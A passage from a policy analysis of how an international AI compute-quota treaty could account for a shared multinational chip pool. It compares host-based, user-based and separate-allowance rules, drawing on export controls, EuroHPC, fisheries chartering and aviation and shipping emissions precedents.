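Critics disliked the uniform allocation. A commentary in the National Law Review pointed out that India and the Solomon Islands would get the same amount, and predicted a "compliance nightmare". *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stressed the harm to countries such as Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data centre industry by 2026. A country that hosts computing for others needs an allocation far larger than its own demand, which is H's difficulty and, on a larger scale, Malaysia's.

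The rule was never applied. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials complained that it reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". They promised a replacement, but the Commerce Department withdrew its draft in March 2026. According to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026), officials had considered in that draft making exports of 200,000 chips or more conditional on foreign investment in American data centres or on security guarantees.

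Formal repeal came in November 2026, as part of a rule on remote access to chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that the rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply any data centre, wherever it is, that will give companies based in embargoed countries access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. The data centre's location still matters in some cases. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying companies based in the United States.

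The Diffusion Rule is therefore a precedent for how to write a territorial allocation, but it provides no evidence of how well one works. One government also imposed it on other countries, whereas treaty members would have to agree on their quotas.

### The pool on H's account

The next table applies the territorial rule to the four states, again in units of 10^26 FLOP a year. It assumes that all their training outside the pool takes place at home.

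| State | Quota | Training at home | Pool | Total charged | Quota left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| H | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | −2.4 |

H's charge is nearly six times its quota. Its own training leaves it 0.1, enough to host about 800 of the pool's 20,000 chips. Moving the pool wouldn't help, because none of the four states could host it within its quota. Even A would reach 4.0 against a quota of 3. Yet the states' combined quotas of 4.7 cover their combined training of 4.6.

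If quotas roughly followed existing chip stocks, only the United States, China and perhaps a few others could host a large shared facility. A planned European Gigafactory, with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the pool's utilisation, would need a quota of 12.5. Putting the shared machine on American or Chinese soil would largely defeat the purpose for the middle-sized powers that Abecassis and colleagues want to bring together.

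One remedy is to give H a larger quota. H needs another 2.4, but doubling its quota, as the Diffusion Rule allowed for trusted countries, would bring it only to 1.0. If the treaty's agency created the extra 2.4, the world's permitted total would rise by that amount, and A, B and C would still have 2.5 of unused quota to spend at home. The partners could instead transfer quota to H. They have just enough between them, but C has only 0.2 to offer for the 0.5 it uses, so A and B would have to make up the difference. Any increase should expire when the pool closes, because otherwise H could close the pool and keep the extra quota for its own training.

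Charging H only for its own use brings its total back to 0.4, well within its quota. The pool's 2.5 must then be charged to another account. If the treaty doesn't provide one, A could move all its training into pools abroad without any of it counting against its quota. H could do the same at home by starting to train in the pool and booking the jobs through a partner. Someone would have to verify whose jobs they were, and the main convenience of the territorial rule was that it made this check unnecessary.

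The partners might also ask for extraterritorial status, so that the site doesn't count as part of H. Even an embassy is legally on the host's territory, although the host's officials may not enter without permission. A treaty could still declare the pool outside H for accounting purposes, but unless it also charged the compute elsewhere, the four states' accounts would total 2.1 while their chips performed 4.6.

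### When the host cannot enter

Even if the pool stays on H's account, its partners may want legal protection from H. They would keep valuable data and weights there, and H could seize the machine in a dispute or copy its contents. The usual protection is to set up an international organisation to run the facility and grant that organisation privileges and immunities.

The UN's arrangements show how much control a host state can give up. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, UN premises and archives are inviolable, UN property is immune from search and confiscation, and courts can't proceed against the UN unless it waives its immunity. American law generally applies inside the UN headquarters in New York, but American officials need the Secretary-General's consent to enter and enforce it. In the 1947 headquarters agreement, the United States also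 agreed to use its powers, on request, to keep the site supplied with electricity.

If the pool had the same terms, H's inspectors would need the director's permission to enter. H couldn't demand the job logs if they formed part of the archives, and its courts couldn't order the operator to stop a run. H could still cut off the electricity, but that might break its agreement with the organisation. H's quota would be charged for 2.5 units of compute on the operator's word, and H would lack the powers that seemed to justify charging it.

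The drafts also leave room for dispute here. Scher and colleagues' draft would require each party to prevent illegal training by "any entity within its jurisdiction", and an organisation with immunity could argue that it isn't within H's jurisdiction. A treaty could settle this by naming the pool and its operator.

The founding agreement could grant narrower immunities, protecting the users' data and weights but waiving immunity in advance for meters, job records and visits by treaty inspectors. It could also allow H to disconnect the power when the treaty's agency finds that a run is about to break the limit. A, B and C would probably prefer this to letting H decide alone. But the agency would then be responsible for much of the enforcement, which would remove much of the reason for charging H.

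### Hosts with quota to spare

A large quota brings the opposite danger. Suppose H's quota were 10 instead of 0.5. It could cover the whole pool with 7.1 left over, enough for two more pools of the same size. A could then use its full quota of 3 at home and another 1.25 in H, for a total of 4.25. A's quota would limit only how much it can train at home.

The effect is much the same as if A had bought tradable permits from H. The cap on the world's total still holds, but the quotas no longer preserve whatever balance between states they were meant to strike. Equal quotas for all countries would make such deals common, because the smallest countries would have the most quota to spare.

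Climate policy has a similar problem in carbon leakage, where strict limits in one country push production and its emissions into another. A steelmaker needs years to build a new mill abroad, but a developer can send a training job over the network to any cluster with idle chips. The host still needs the chips, and Scher and colleagues' draft requires approval for transfers between parties, with a presumption that the agency will grant it. The agency would therefore probably record a build-up of chips in the host state without stopping it.

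A host may also attract business by checking jobs less closely. It earns fees on every job but loses quota for every FLOP it reports, so it has an incentive to underreport. If H declared that the pool ran at 30% utilisation instead of 40%, its charge would fall from 2.5 to about 1.9, and 30% is plausible for a large training run. The users would have no reason to correct the figure. A host outside the treaty would have no quota, so it wouldn't need to underreport.

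Similar problems have already arisen under export controls. In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The bureau's 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The Vanguard USA reported that the Commerce Department also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. These cases concern access to chips rather than compute quotas, but the same companies could also use foreign subsidiaries or rented chips to get around a territorial quota.

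A treaty could limit how much training a state's companies do abroad, much as the Diffusion Rule limited where universal validated end users could put their chips. The rule's percentages would be far too strict for a shared facility. A does 45% of its training in the pool, and a 7% ceiling would cut that amount from 1.25 to 0.19. A looser ceiling might allow pools while still discouraging companies from moving all or most of their training abroad. To apply any ceiling, the agency would need to know the home country of the developer responsible for each job in the host's data centres.

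## Charging the states that use the pool

If the treaty's agency knows which state is behind each job, it can charge that state's quota instead of H's. To do this, the pool's operator identifies the customer, and the agency assigns the customer to a state. If customers from several states share a job, someone has to divide the charge among those states. The agency then debits the quotas.

Suppose a company from B books 2,000 of the pool's chips for 30 days, which comes to about 2×10^24 FLOP. The operator reports the job, the agency confirms that the company belongs to B, and B has that much less compute to use that year. H's account doesn't change. The hard part is establishing who the customer is and which state it belongs to.

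### Shared supercomputers and chartered fishing boats

European governments already divide time on shared supercomputers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body, buys the machines together with national governments. Article 17 of *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* sets the EU's share of the time on each machine in proportion to its share of the costs, capped at 50% for the largest machines and 35% for mid-range ones. The remaining time goes to the host country or, if several countries paid together, to all of them, and they agree on the split.

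Half of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, belongs to EuroHPC, and the other half belongs to eleven countries in proportion to what each paid. Each country allocates its share under its own policies, and LUMI's *Resource allocation* describes the machine as "an extension to national resources". A user-based quota would similarly count A's half of the pooled machine as part of A's computing, even though the machine is in H.

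EuroHPC has no quotas, so it is a precedent for dividing computing time but not for charging it to states. Its governing board must monitor how much of the EU's time each country's users receive and can then adjust access, which is the closest EuroHPC comes to a ledger. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) keeps the link between payment and time for the EU's planned AI gigafactories.

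Fisheries offer a closer match for the charge itself. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch quotas for its members, and a member may charter a fishing boat that flies another country's flag. Under paragraph 5 of ICCAT's chartering rules (ICCAT 2013), the catch counts against the quota of the country that charters the boat. The flag state must consent to the charter, and both countries remain responsible for the boat's compliance. Similarly, H could keep its duty to stop illegal runs in the pool while A's jobs count against A's quota.

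The analogy with chartered fishing boats is imperfect. A boat may work under only one charter at a time, but the pool serves many customers at once and needs separate records for each job. The crew must normally land the catch in the chartering country's ports or under its direct supervision, which gives officials a chance to weigh it, whereas a trained model leaves over a network. ICCAT also allows charters mainly as a first step in developing a country's own fishery, and NAFO, the fisheries organisation for the North-West Atlantic, limits chartered fishing to six months a year. A state that relied on a pool permanently would go further than either body intended for boats.

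The ICCAT text bars a chartered boat from using the flag state's quota only "to the extent possible", a qualifier that isn't worth copying. If a compute treaty included it, A's developers could argue for using H's quota whenever their own ran out.

### Assigning a company to a state

Universities and government institutes are easy to assign to a state, but companies are harder. For example, a hypothetical company, Tern, runs the 2×10^24 FLOP job above. It is registered in C and headquartered in B, its majority owner is in A, and most of its researchers are in H.

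| Test | State charged | Evidence | How Tern could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | C | Company register | Register a subsidiary elsewhere |
| Headquarters | B | Where senior managers work | Move a few managers |
| Ultimate owner | A | Ownership records, through every holding company | Sell the controlling stake, or hide it |
| Place of the staff | H | Employment contracts, login records | Hire or move researchers |

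Place of incorporation is the easiest test to apply. ICCAT requires a chartering company to be legally established in the chartering country, and EuroHPC admits users "residing, established or located" in eligible countries. But these rules determine who may take part, and countries often welcome foreign-owned companies that set up locally. Under a quota, the same test would let a company choose which state is charged for its compute, at only the cost of registering there.

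Charging the state where the staff work makes sense if the quota is meant to slow or share out progress, because the people who run the experiments learn from them. EuroHPC applies a version of this rule to its half of LUMI. According to LUMI's *Get Started*, the lead researcher must have an employment contract with the applying organisation that lasts at least three months beyond the end of the allocation. This works well for one academic team. A company with researchers in four countries would need a further rule for dividing its computing jobs among those states, and it could put new staff in whichever state had quota to spare.

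Ownership is harder to rearrange for one job, but an ownership test can produce odd results. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by Alphabet, an American company. The test would charge the United States for training that people in London direct, and Britain would have a leading AI laboratory whose training did not count against its quota. Some companies also have so many small shareholders that nobody controls them.

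Under the gigafactory rules, the organisation that represents a consortium must be registered and headquartered in the EU and controlled by people or companies established there. Control can be indirect or come from something other than shares, and its definition comes partly from the EU's anti-money-laundering law. The *Tender Specifications* (2026) for the gigafactories include a declaration of ownership and control, with guidance on when a company counts as non-EU controlled.

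A combined test works for admission because a company that fails any part stays out, but a quota system has to assign every job to exactly one state. Tern would fail a combined test in all four states, so its compute would go uncharged. The treaty should therefore rank the tests. The agency could charge the state where the company's ultimate owner has its headquarters, use the company's own headquarters if nobody controls it, and use its place of incorporation only if the headquarters is unclear.

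Under this ranking, Tern's compute counts against A's quota. A's government has power over the parent company, though it may object that the work happens elsewhere. Fisheries rules also give some weight to a state's power over owners. ICCAT asks flag states to ensure, as far as their law allows, that the owners of large boats on its register are citizens or companies of the flag state, so that they can be penalized.

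A customer from outside the treaty has no quota to charge. ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, deals with the same problem in fishing by letting only its members charter boats. The pool could similarly refuse an outside customer unless a member state agreed in advance to have the compute charged to its own quota.

### Jobs that several states share

Suppose institutes in A, B and C train one model together, using 8×10^24 FLOP. A's institute pays 70% of the bill, B's 20% and C's 10%. The chip-hours come from the three states' shares of pool time in the usual proportions of 50, 30 and 20%. The charges below are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

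| Basis for dividing the job | A | B | C | Part of C's yearly quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid | 5.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4% |
| Hours used | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 8% |
| Equal shares | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 13% |

Payments leave invoices, but these don't always help decide which state to charge. EuroHPC gives public-sector researchers free use of the EU's share of computing time, so their projects have no bill to divide. Partners may also contribute data or staff, which have no agreed price. C could also ask A to pay C's part of the bill, then repay A through an unrelated contract.

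Charging equal shares requires almost no record-keeping, but the partners can lower their charges by adding a partner that does no work. If an institute in H joined in name only, A, B and C would each be charged 2.0 instead of 2.67, and the rest would count against H's quota.

Booked hours are the best default for splitting the charge. The pool has to record them anyway, and a partner that books more than its fair share uses up machine time it has paid for, which discourages shifting the charge. If the partners prefer another split, the treaty could allow it as long as every state involved accepts it before the job starts and the shares add up to the whole. That amounts to transferring quota, so a treaty that bans transfers should also ban these agreements.

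However the partners divide the charge, the job still counts as one run of 8×10^24 FLOP under the run limit.

EuroHPC sometimes avoids splitting a joint project's compute use among countries. Destination Earth, an EU project to build a digital replica of the planet, received 5% of EuroHPC JU's own compute time on three machines, so no country had to give up part of its national share. The pool could cover a joint project this way only if it had its own quota.

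### Time that nobody uses

States will sometimes reserve time and leave the chips idle. If C did this with its fifth of the pool for three months, the unused capacity would be 0.125×10^26 FLOP, more than half of C's yearly quota. Charging C for it would count computation that no chip performed. If A then used the reserved time for its own jobs, the agency would charge the same chip-hours twice, to C for the booking and to A for the work.

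A quota limits computation, and no training happens during an idle reservation, although it deprives other users of the machine. One reason to charge for idle reservations anyway is that free ones encourage hoarding. Some services do ration bookings. Researchers on the EU's science cloud spend credits when they reserve or use capacity, and the EOSC EU Node's *Access policy* doesn't let them carry credits into another period. But those credits are meant to ration access to a service, which is a different purpose from a quota's.

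The pool can discourage hoarding through its own booking rules. Under LUMI's *Resource cut-off policy* (2026), most non-industrial projects lose 40% of their original allocation if they have used no more than 40% of it after six months. A project with a million GPU-hours that had used 300,000 would have 300,000 left instead of 700,000. The pool could adopt a similar policy or charge a fee for unused bookings, and the agency would debit quotas only for work the chips did.

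### The pool on the users' accounts

With each state's pool use on its own account, the example looks like this, in units of 10^26 FLOP a year:

| State | Quota | Training at home | Use of the pool | Total charged | Quota left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| H (host) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

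The accounts add up to 4.6, which is what the chips performed, so the rule counts all the compute exactly once. H can host the pool without giving up any of its own training. If every state keeps to its quota, total training stays within the global limit.

To stay within its quota, however, C can use only 40% of the pool time its partners promised it. If it ran its 4,000 chips from 1 January, it would have to stop in late May. If C paid for a fifth of the chips, which were estimated earlier to cost $625 million in total, it spent $125 million. Of that, $75 million went toward chip time that C can't legally use for training.

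In one sense this is not a problem, because C would have hit the same ceiling with 4,000 chips at home, and it signed up for a larger share of the pool than its quota could cover. But small states may depend on shared machines much more than large ones. Norway is paying €20.4 million towards LUMI-AI, a new supercomputer in Finland. Norway's share alone provides more computing power than its most powerful national machine, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). If quotas were based on the chips each country already had at home, a user rule would penalise the states with the most reason to pool.

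C would probably ask for a quota of 0.5. This increase is much smaller than the extra 2.4 that H would need under a territorial rule, but it would raise the world's permitted total by 0.3, enough for three more models at the run limit every year, unless other states gave up the same amount. It would also set an awkward precedent, since any state could commit to more pool time than its quota covered and then ask for a higher quota.

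C could instead buy quota. If each permit covers 10^23 FLOP, C needs 300 a year. The global total stays the same, but every year C pays for quota its partners received free, on top of its share of the pool. C is also in a weak bargaining position, because B and H can spare only 0.15 between them and it has to deal with A unless a state outside the pool is selling. Once C has paid for its chips, A can charge nearly as much as the idle time is worth to C. Buying the permits under a long contract before joining the pool would remove most of A's leverage.

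Fisheries bodies have arranged transfers of this kind for smaller quota holders. For South Atlantic swordfish, ICCAT authorised South Africa, Japan and the United States to transfer 50 tonnes each to Namibia, and the United States to transfer 25 tonnes each to Côte d'Ivoire and Belize. Members can ask for a review of the transfers every year. Annual reviews would worry C, which has to pay for a machine that lasts several years.

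The partners could also set their pool shares to fit their quotas from the start. A would take 60% of the time, B 32%, and C 8% instead of 20%. The pool would still be fully used, and nobody would need a permit. But A and B would have no quota left for growth, and C would get less than half the compute it wanted.

### Companies that could choose which state pays

A multinational company can shift its charges between quotas more easily than any of these states can. Suppose pool use by one company from A contributes 0.4 to A's total of 2.75. Under an incorporation test, the company could register a subsidiary in D, another treaty member with plenty of unused quota, and book its jobs through that subsidiary. A's total would fall to 2.35, and A's other developers could use the difference. D's government might welcome the fees, as some countries do when they register foreign ships. Switching quotas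 would be harder under a territorial rule, because the company would first have to find chips in another country.

A's quota would then no longer limit A's companies, and if the treaty capped permit purchases, the company would have got around the cap.

Tracing ownership up to the parent company stops a company from shifting its use to another state's quota by booking through a subsidiary there. The parent could still move its own headquarters, so the agency might fix each corporate group's state for several years and reconsider only after a real change of control. Under the EU's gigafactory rules, a facility's public funders must similarly approve any substantial change in its ultimate ownership that affects their interests. A pool could require its largest customers to report changes in their own ultimate ownership before booking more time.

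All this depends on know-your-customer checks, like those banks use to learn who owns and controls an account. Supercomputing centres already do some of this checking. Under its *Access Policy* (2024), the Italian centre CINECA gives usernames to authorised individuals. EuroHPC JU's draft *Hosting Agreement* (2022), for a machine that Greece shares with Cyprus, North Macedonia and Montenegro, requires traceable, auditable records of access time and, on request, an audit procedure that covers user identification.

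Such records show who logged in and how much time they used. To count a job against the right state's quota, the operator also needs to know who employs the user, who ultimately controls the employer, who is paying and who ordered the job. It would check the answers against company registers before the job began. The agency could then give each corporate group a permanent number and record all its subsidiaries' jobs under that number. ICCAT similarly requires large commercial fishing boats to have an International Maritime Organization (IMO) number or an equivalent. An IMO number stays with a ship when its name or flag changes.

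Resellers complicate the checks. If a cloud company books 5,000 chips and rents them to forty customers, the operator deals only with the cloud company. The treaty could require resellers to check their own customers and pass on the results, and could count any unidentified use against the quota of the reseller's home state. That state would have a reason to make the reseller cooperate. The agency would have to keep the names confidential, since a list of who is training what would be valuable to competitors.

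The operator could reserve full checks for customers whose jobs add up to more than 10^22 FLOP in a year, since fully checking every student project would waste effort. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring single runs at the same level. A customer using 2,000 of the pool's chips would pass that threshold in about three and a half hours. The threshold has to apply to the whole corporate group, or a company could avoid full checks by spreading its work over many small accounts.

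Even careful checks can miss an independent contractor. A company in B, with its own owners and staff, might train a model for a client in A. Its papers would all be genuine, and the compute would count against B's quota. The operator can ask the contractor to name its client, but may discover a false answer only by finding out who receives the weights.

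## Giving the pool its own allowance: the precedent of aviation and shipping emissions

The treaty could also leave the pool off every national account. The agency would give the pool its own yearly allowance of FLOP and subtract the compute each job uses. H could then host the machine without losing any quota, C could use its whole fifth, and nobody would have to decide which state a company like Tern belongs to.

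Governments have treated the fuel for international flights and voyages similarly since the 1990s. They estimate and report the emissions but leave them out of the national totals that their climate targets limit. The emissions kept growing, and three decades later they still have no binding worldwide cap. How well this precedent applies to the pool depends on how far the accounting is to blame, because aviation and shipping also faced obstacles that a computing facility wouldn't.

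### Eight options for aviation fuel

A plane may take on fuel in one country, belong to an airline from another, and burn most of the fuel over international waters. According to the UNFCCC secretariat's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport*, the members of the UN climate convention in 1995 invited two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), to help work out which countries should be responsible for the emissions from such international transport.

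The convention's technical body, the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), took on the work and considered eight options in 1996. The table below takes its list of options from the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* and adds the nearest equivalent for the pool in the middle column.

| Who answers for a flight's emissions | Nearest equivalent for the pool | On SBSTA's 1996 shortlist |
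|---|---|---|
| 1. No country | No state's quota | yes |
| 2. All countries, in proportion to their national emissions | All member states, in proportion to their other training | no |
| 3. The country where the fuel is sold | The host state | yes |
| 4. The country of the airline, the operator or the aircraft's registration | The state of the company that runs the job | yes |
| 5. The aircraft's country of departure or destination, or both | The state that sends the job, or the one that receives the model | yes |
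| 6. The passengers' or cargo's country of departure or destination, or both | The state that supplies the data, or the one that receives the model | yes |
| 7. The passengers' country of origin or the cargo owner's country | The state whose company owns the model | no |
| 8. The country whose national space the plane is in | The state where the chips are | no |

SBSTA's members had eight criteria for judging these methods. Five also apply to compute: whether a government could control the emissions assigned to it, whether the data were precise enough, whether the method made the polluter pay, whether it was fair, and whether it covered all international emissions. The other three concerned the range of greenhouse gases, the use of one method for both planes and ships, and forecasting.

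Option 2 needs almost no new data. International aviation produced about 1.3% of the world's carbon dioxide in 1990, so every country would have added about 1.3% to its total. But countries with plenty of hydroelectric or nuclear power, such as France and Sweden, would have added very little however much their people flew. Outside the pool, A uses 1.5 units of training compute a year, H uses 0.4 and B uses 0.2, where a unit is 10^26 FLOP. If the agency divided the pool's 2.5 units in those proportions, it would assign 1.79 to A, 0.48 to H and 0.24 to B. This result is odder still, because the agency would assign nothing to C, which uses a fifth of the pool, and would assign a share to H, which doesn't use the pool at all.

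Assigning emissions by national space would have missed those from fuel that planes burn over the high seas. Computing has no such gap because all the pool's chips are in H, so options 3 and 8 lead to the same result.

Fuel sales were the easiest to measure because governments already recorded them. Airlines could get round a count based on fuel sales by tankering, which means filling up where fuel is cheap and carrying the surplus to the next airport. Developers could do something similar with synthetic data. If work in the pool did not count against A's quota, A could generate its training text there and save its quota for the training run at home.

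Charging by nationality has the weakness already seen with Tern, since an airline can register in another country. Charging by destination works better for planes than for models, because a plane lands in one place, while a developer can send copies of a model's weights to every partner at once.

Exported electricity physically resembles the pool more than a flight does. The secretariat considered it in the same year, and UNFCCC (1996) set out two methods for assigning the emissions. Under the first, the country that generates the power counts all of them. Under the second, the importer counts the emissions from the power it receives and the exporter deducts them, using a figure they agree on. The secretariat noted that even a poor estimate would leave the two countries' combined total correct, as long as both used the same one. It also listed questions that the second method would have to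 settle, such as how to handle trades among more than two countries.

Governments stayed with the first method. A power station doesn't move, so they had a workable default and didn't need a separate account. The pool doesn't move either. The best reason for leaving aviation fuel out of national totals is that so much of it burns outside any country, and that reason doesn't apply to the pool. A separate allowance needs a different justification, such as sparing a host that uses none of the compute from having it counted against its quota, or supporting research that all the partners share.

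### A default that lasted thirty years

SBSTA's members had not chosen a method when governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. The protocol set emission targets for industrialised countries. Article 2(2) also required those countries to pursue limits on emissions from aviation and marine fuel, working through ICAO and the IMO, but it set no numerical target for either agency. UNFCCC explains that these emissions are not in the national totals, so the countries' targets don't apply to them.

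In 1999 the European Union said it might accept leaving the emissions unallocated if ICAO and the IMO made demonstrable progress, but it also wanted SBSTA to be able to settle on another method by 2005. Its members did not agree on what that method should be. When Denmark surveyed EU governments and the European Commission in December 2002, only three of the seven that had replied by the deadline ranked the options, and each had a different favourite. For aviation, the Commission preferred to allocate emissions by fuel sales, and Spain preferred to allocate them by the airline's nationality. Austria wanted to cap airlines and shipping companies instead of countries.

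The deadline passed. According to the UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA*, the parties couldn't agree on substantial conclusions in May 2005. At every session from 2010 to 2017, SBSTA noted the information from ICAO and the IMO and invited them to send more. In 2019 the parties couldn't agree on any conclusions. In November 2025 they moved the item to the June 2026 session, thirty years after the options paper.

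"No allocation" was one of the options, and also the default if countries did not agree, so a country that was content to leave these emissions out did not have to persuade the others. The pool's users would have the same advantage if a compute treaty left the pool uncounted until members agreed on a method. It would be safer to count the pool's compute against its users' quotas from the first day, and to give the pool its own allowance only after members have agreed on its size.

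### Five ways to divide shipping emissions

The delay is easier to understand from the emissions each method would have assigned to particular countries. Selin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) calculated these for ships in 2015 in *Mitigation of CO2 emissions from international shipping through national allocation*. They tracked ships by their broadcast position signals, estimated emissions from engine power and speed, and looked up about 44,000 of the ships in a commercial register. This gave 690 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, of which they could assign 656 million to countries. For allocation by fuel sales, they used separate statistics, which gave a total of 662 million tonnes.

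| Country charged | Largest addition (million tonnes) | Largest increase in a national total |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ship is registered (its flag) | Panama, 119 | Marshall Islands, 51,203% |
| Where the ship's owner is | Japan, 84 | Marshall Islands, 610% |
| Where the operator is, who decides how to employ the ship | Japan, 68 | Marshall Islands, 398% |
| Where the manager is, who runs the ship from day to day | Greece, 81 | Marshall Islands, 399% |
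| Where the fuel is sold | Singapore, 141 | Malta, 281% |

Each method would have assigned 69% to 75% of the emissions to ten countries, but the ten differed between methods. The choice would have made little difference to China and the United States, whose totals would have risen by less than 1% in each case. Small countries could have gained or lost a great deal. Ships owned by Japanese companies emitted 84 million tonnes, and allocating emissions by flag would have assigned 62% of that to Panama. The flag and fuel methods would have assigned more than 60% of emissions to countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while the other three would have assigned more than 70% to its members.

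The pool raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. H's total charge is 2.9 if the rule charges the host and 0.4 if it charges the users. Most ships are simpler, because 74% of those in international service have their owner, operator and manager in one country. Similarly, if a company owned a data centre in its home state and trained only its own models there, almost any rule would charge that state.

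Selin and colleagues recommend counting a ship's emissions against the owner's country. Ships last about 25 years and the owner chooses the ship and its engine, so the owner has the most control over future emissions. In an earlier study that they cite, Heitmann and Khalilian preferred the operator. For compute, the same reasoning favours counting operations against the user states, because the chips' owners decide how much capacity the pool has, but whoever orders a job decides how many operations go into a model.

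These figures use ship registrations from 2015, when none of the methods was in force. If emissions had been assigned by flag, many owners would probably have re-registered their ships in countries outside the system, and the Marshall Islands might have lost its fleet long before it had to cut emissions.

### Offsets for airlines and a price for ships

International aviation's carbon dioxide emissions more than doubled between 1990 and 2019, and shipping's rose by well over half. Selin and colleagues cite an IMO projection that, without stronger measures, shipping emissions could be up to 50% higher in 2050 than in 2018.

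In 2016, ICAO's members agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines offset the industry's emissions above a baseline by buying credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, such as forest protection. The baseline was initially the 2019 level, and since 2024 it has been 85% of that level. Until the end of 2026, states could choose whether to take part. Airlines owed no credits for 2021 to 2023 because the pandemic had sharply cut traffic.

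Offsets also bring back double counting. If an airline pays for a forest project in Brazil, both the airline and Brazil may claim the reduction. The Danish agency reports that a British advisory body, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, warned of this in 2002 and argued that aviation would have to enter the national inventories if it joined emissions trading. A pool with its own allowance would need a similar safeguard. Whenever it bought permits from a state, that state's quota would have to fall by the same amount.

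The IMO's members began adopting efficiency and fuel-reporting rules in 2011, but did not approve a price on emissions until April 2025, as part of their Net-Zero Framework. The framework would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85% of the industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). It would require ships to lower their emissions per unit of energy, with two levels of target. A ship that missed a target would have to buy "remedial units", priced by how far it fell short, and the money would go into a fund that helps developing countries clean up their shipping.

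The members approved the framework but have never adopted it. In October 2025 they voted to postpone the decision for a year. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had threatened to retaliate against countries that supported it. The members kept the text unchanged at another session in the spring of 2026. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reports that a working group met for five days that November without agreeing on a text, although most of the states that spoke still supported the design.

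In December 2026 the members used the day set aside for the adoption vote to continue negotiating, then approved a weaker outline as the basis for the next round. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline has a single level of target that later splits into two, with no figures for either. A company that missed its target could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might profit from doing so. The measures can't start before 2029. The original framework could technically still be adopted, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, thinks this is increasingly unlikely.

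Neither scheme would limit total emissions even if it worked as intended. Airlines may emit as much as they like if they buy enough credits, and shipping emissions can rise with traffic even as each unit of energy becomes cleaner. The equivalents for the pool would be a fee for every job above some baseline, or an efficiency standard for its chips. Because a treaty allowance is a fixed quantity, it would be stricter than anything ICAO or the IMO has agreed.

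### How much was the accounting to blame?

Because these emissions were left out of national targets, a government that expanded an airport didn't have to cut emissions elsewhere to stay within its target. The exclusion also gave opponents of later limits an argument. After the Paris Agreement of 2015, the United States, China, India and Brazil rejected reduction targets for shipping at the IMO. Selin and colleagues report that they did so on the grounds that the agreement didn't cover international transport.

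In the European Union, emissions from domestic transport, which count toward national totals, rose by about a quarter between 1990 and 2019, while those from international aviation, which don't count, more than doubled. The difference is consistent with counting helping to limit emissions, though air travel was also growing much faster than driving for other reasons.

Counting aviation and shipping emissions in national totals would have left many of them without a limit, because Kyoto's targets applied only to industrialised countries and the United States never ratified the protocol. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, more than a third of aviation emissions would have gone to countries without targets if they had been assigned by fuel sales or by route. Assigning shipping emissions to the country where each ship is registered would have moved much of the total to places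 such as Panama and Liberia, which also had no targets.

Clean fuel is also expensive. In October 2026, sustainable methanol delivered in Singapore cost $48.47 per gigajoule, against $22.78 for ordinary fuel oil, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026). Low-carbon fuels make up less than 1% of what ships burn. Different accounting might have pushed governments to subsidise these fuels, but it wouldn't have made them cheap. A compute limit has an advantage here because a developer can comply by running fewer jobs.

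The politics would have been hard in any forum. The United States rejects any global carbon tax, according to MarineLink's *Global Shipping Carbon Price Deal Unlikely as IMO Deadlock Persists* (2026), and oil-producing states object to penalties on conventional fuel. The IMO's rules also treat all members alike, whereas the climate convention expects more of rich countries, so states disagreed about which principle should govern shipping. Some delegations doubted that the IMO had the power to act, arguing that mandatory payments fall outside the part of its pollution convention that the framework would amend, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The drafters of a compute treaty could avoid this dispute over legal power by stating that the agency may set and enforce the pool's allowance.

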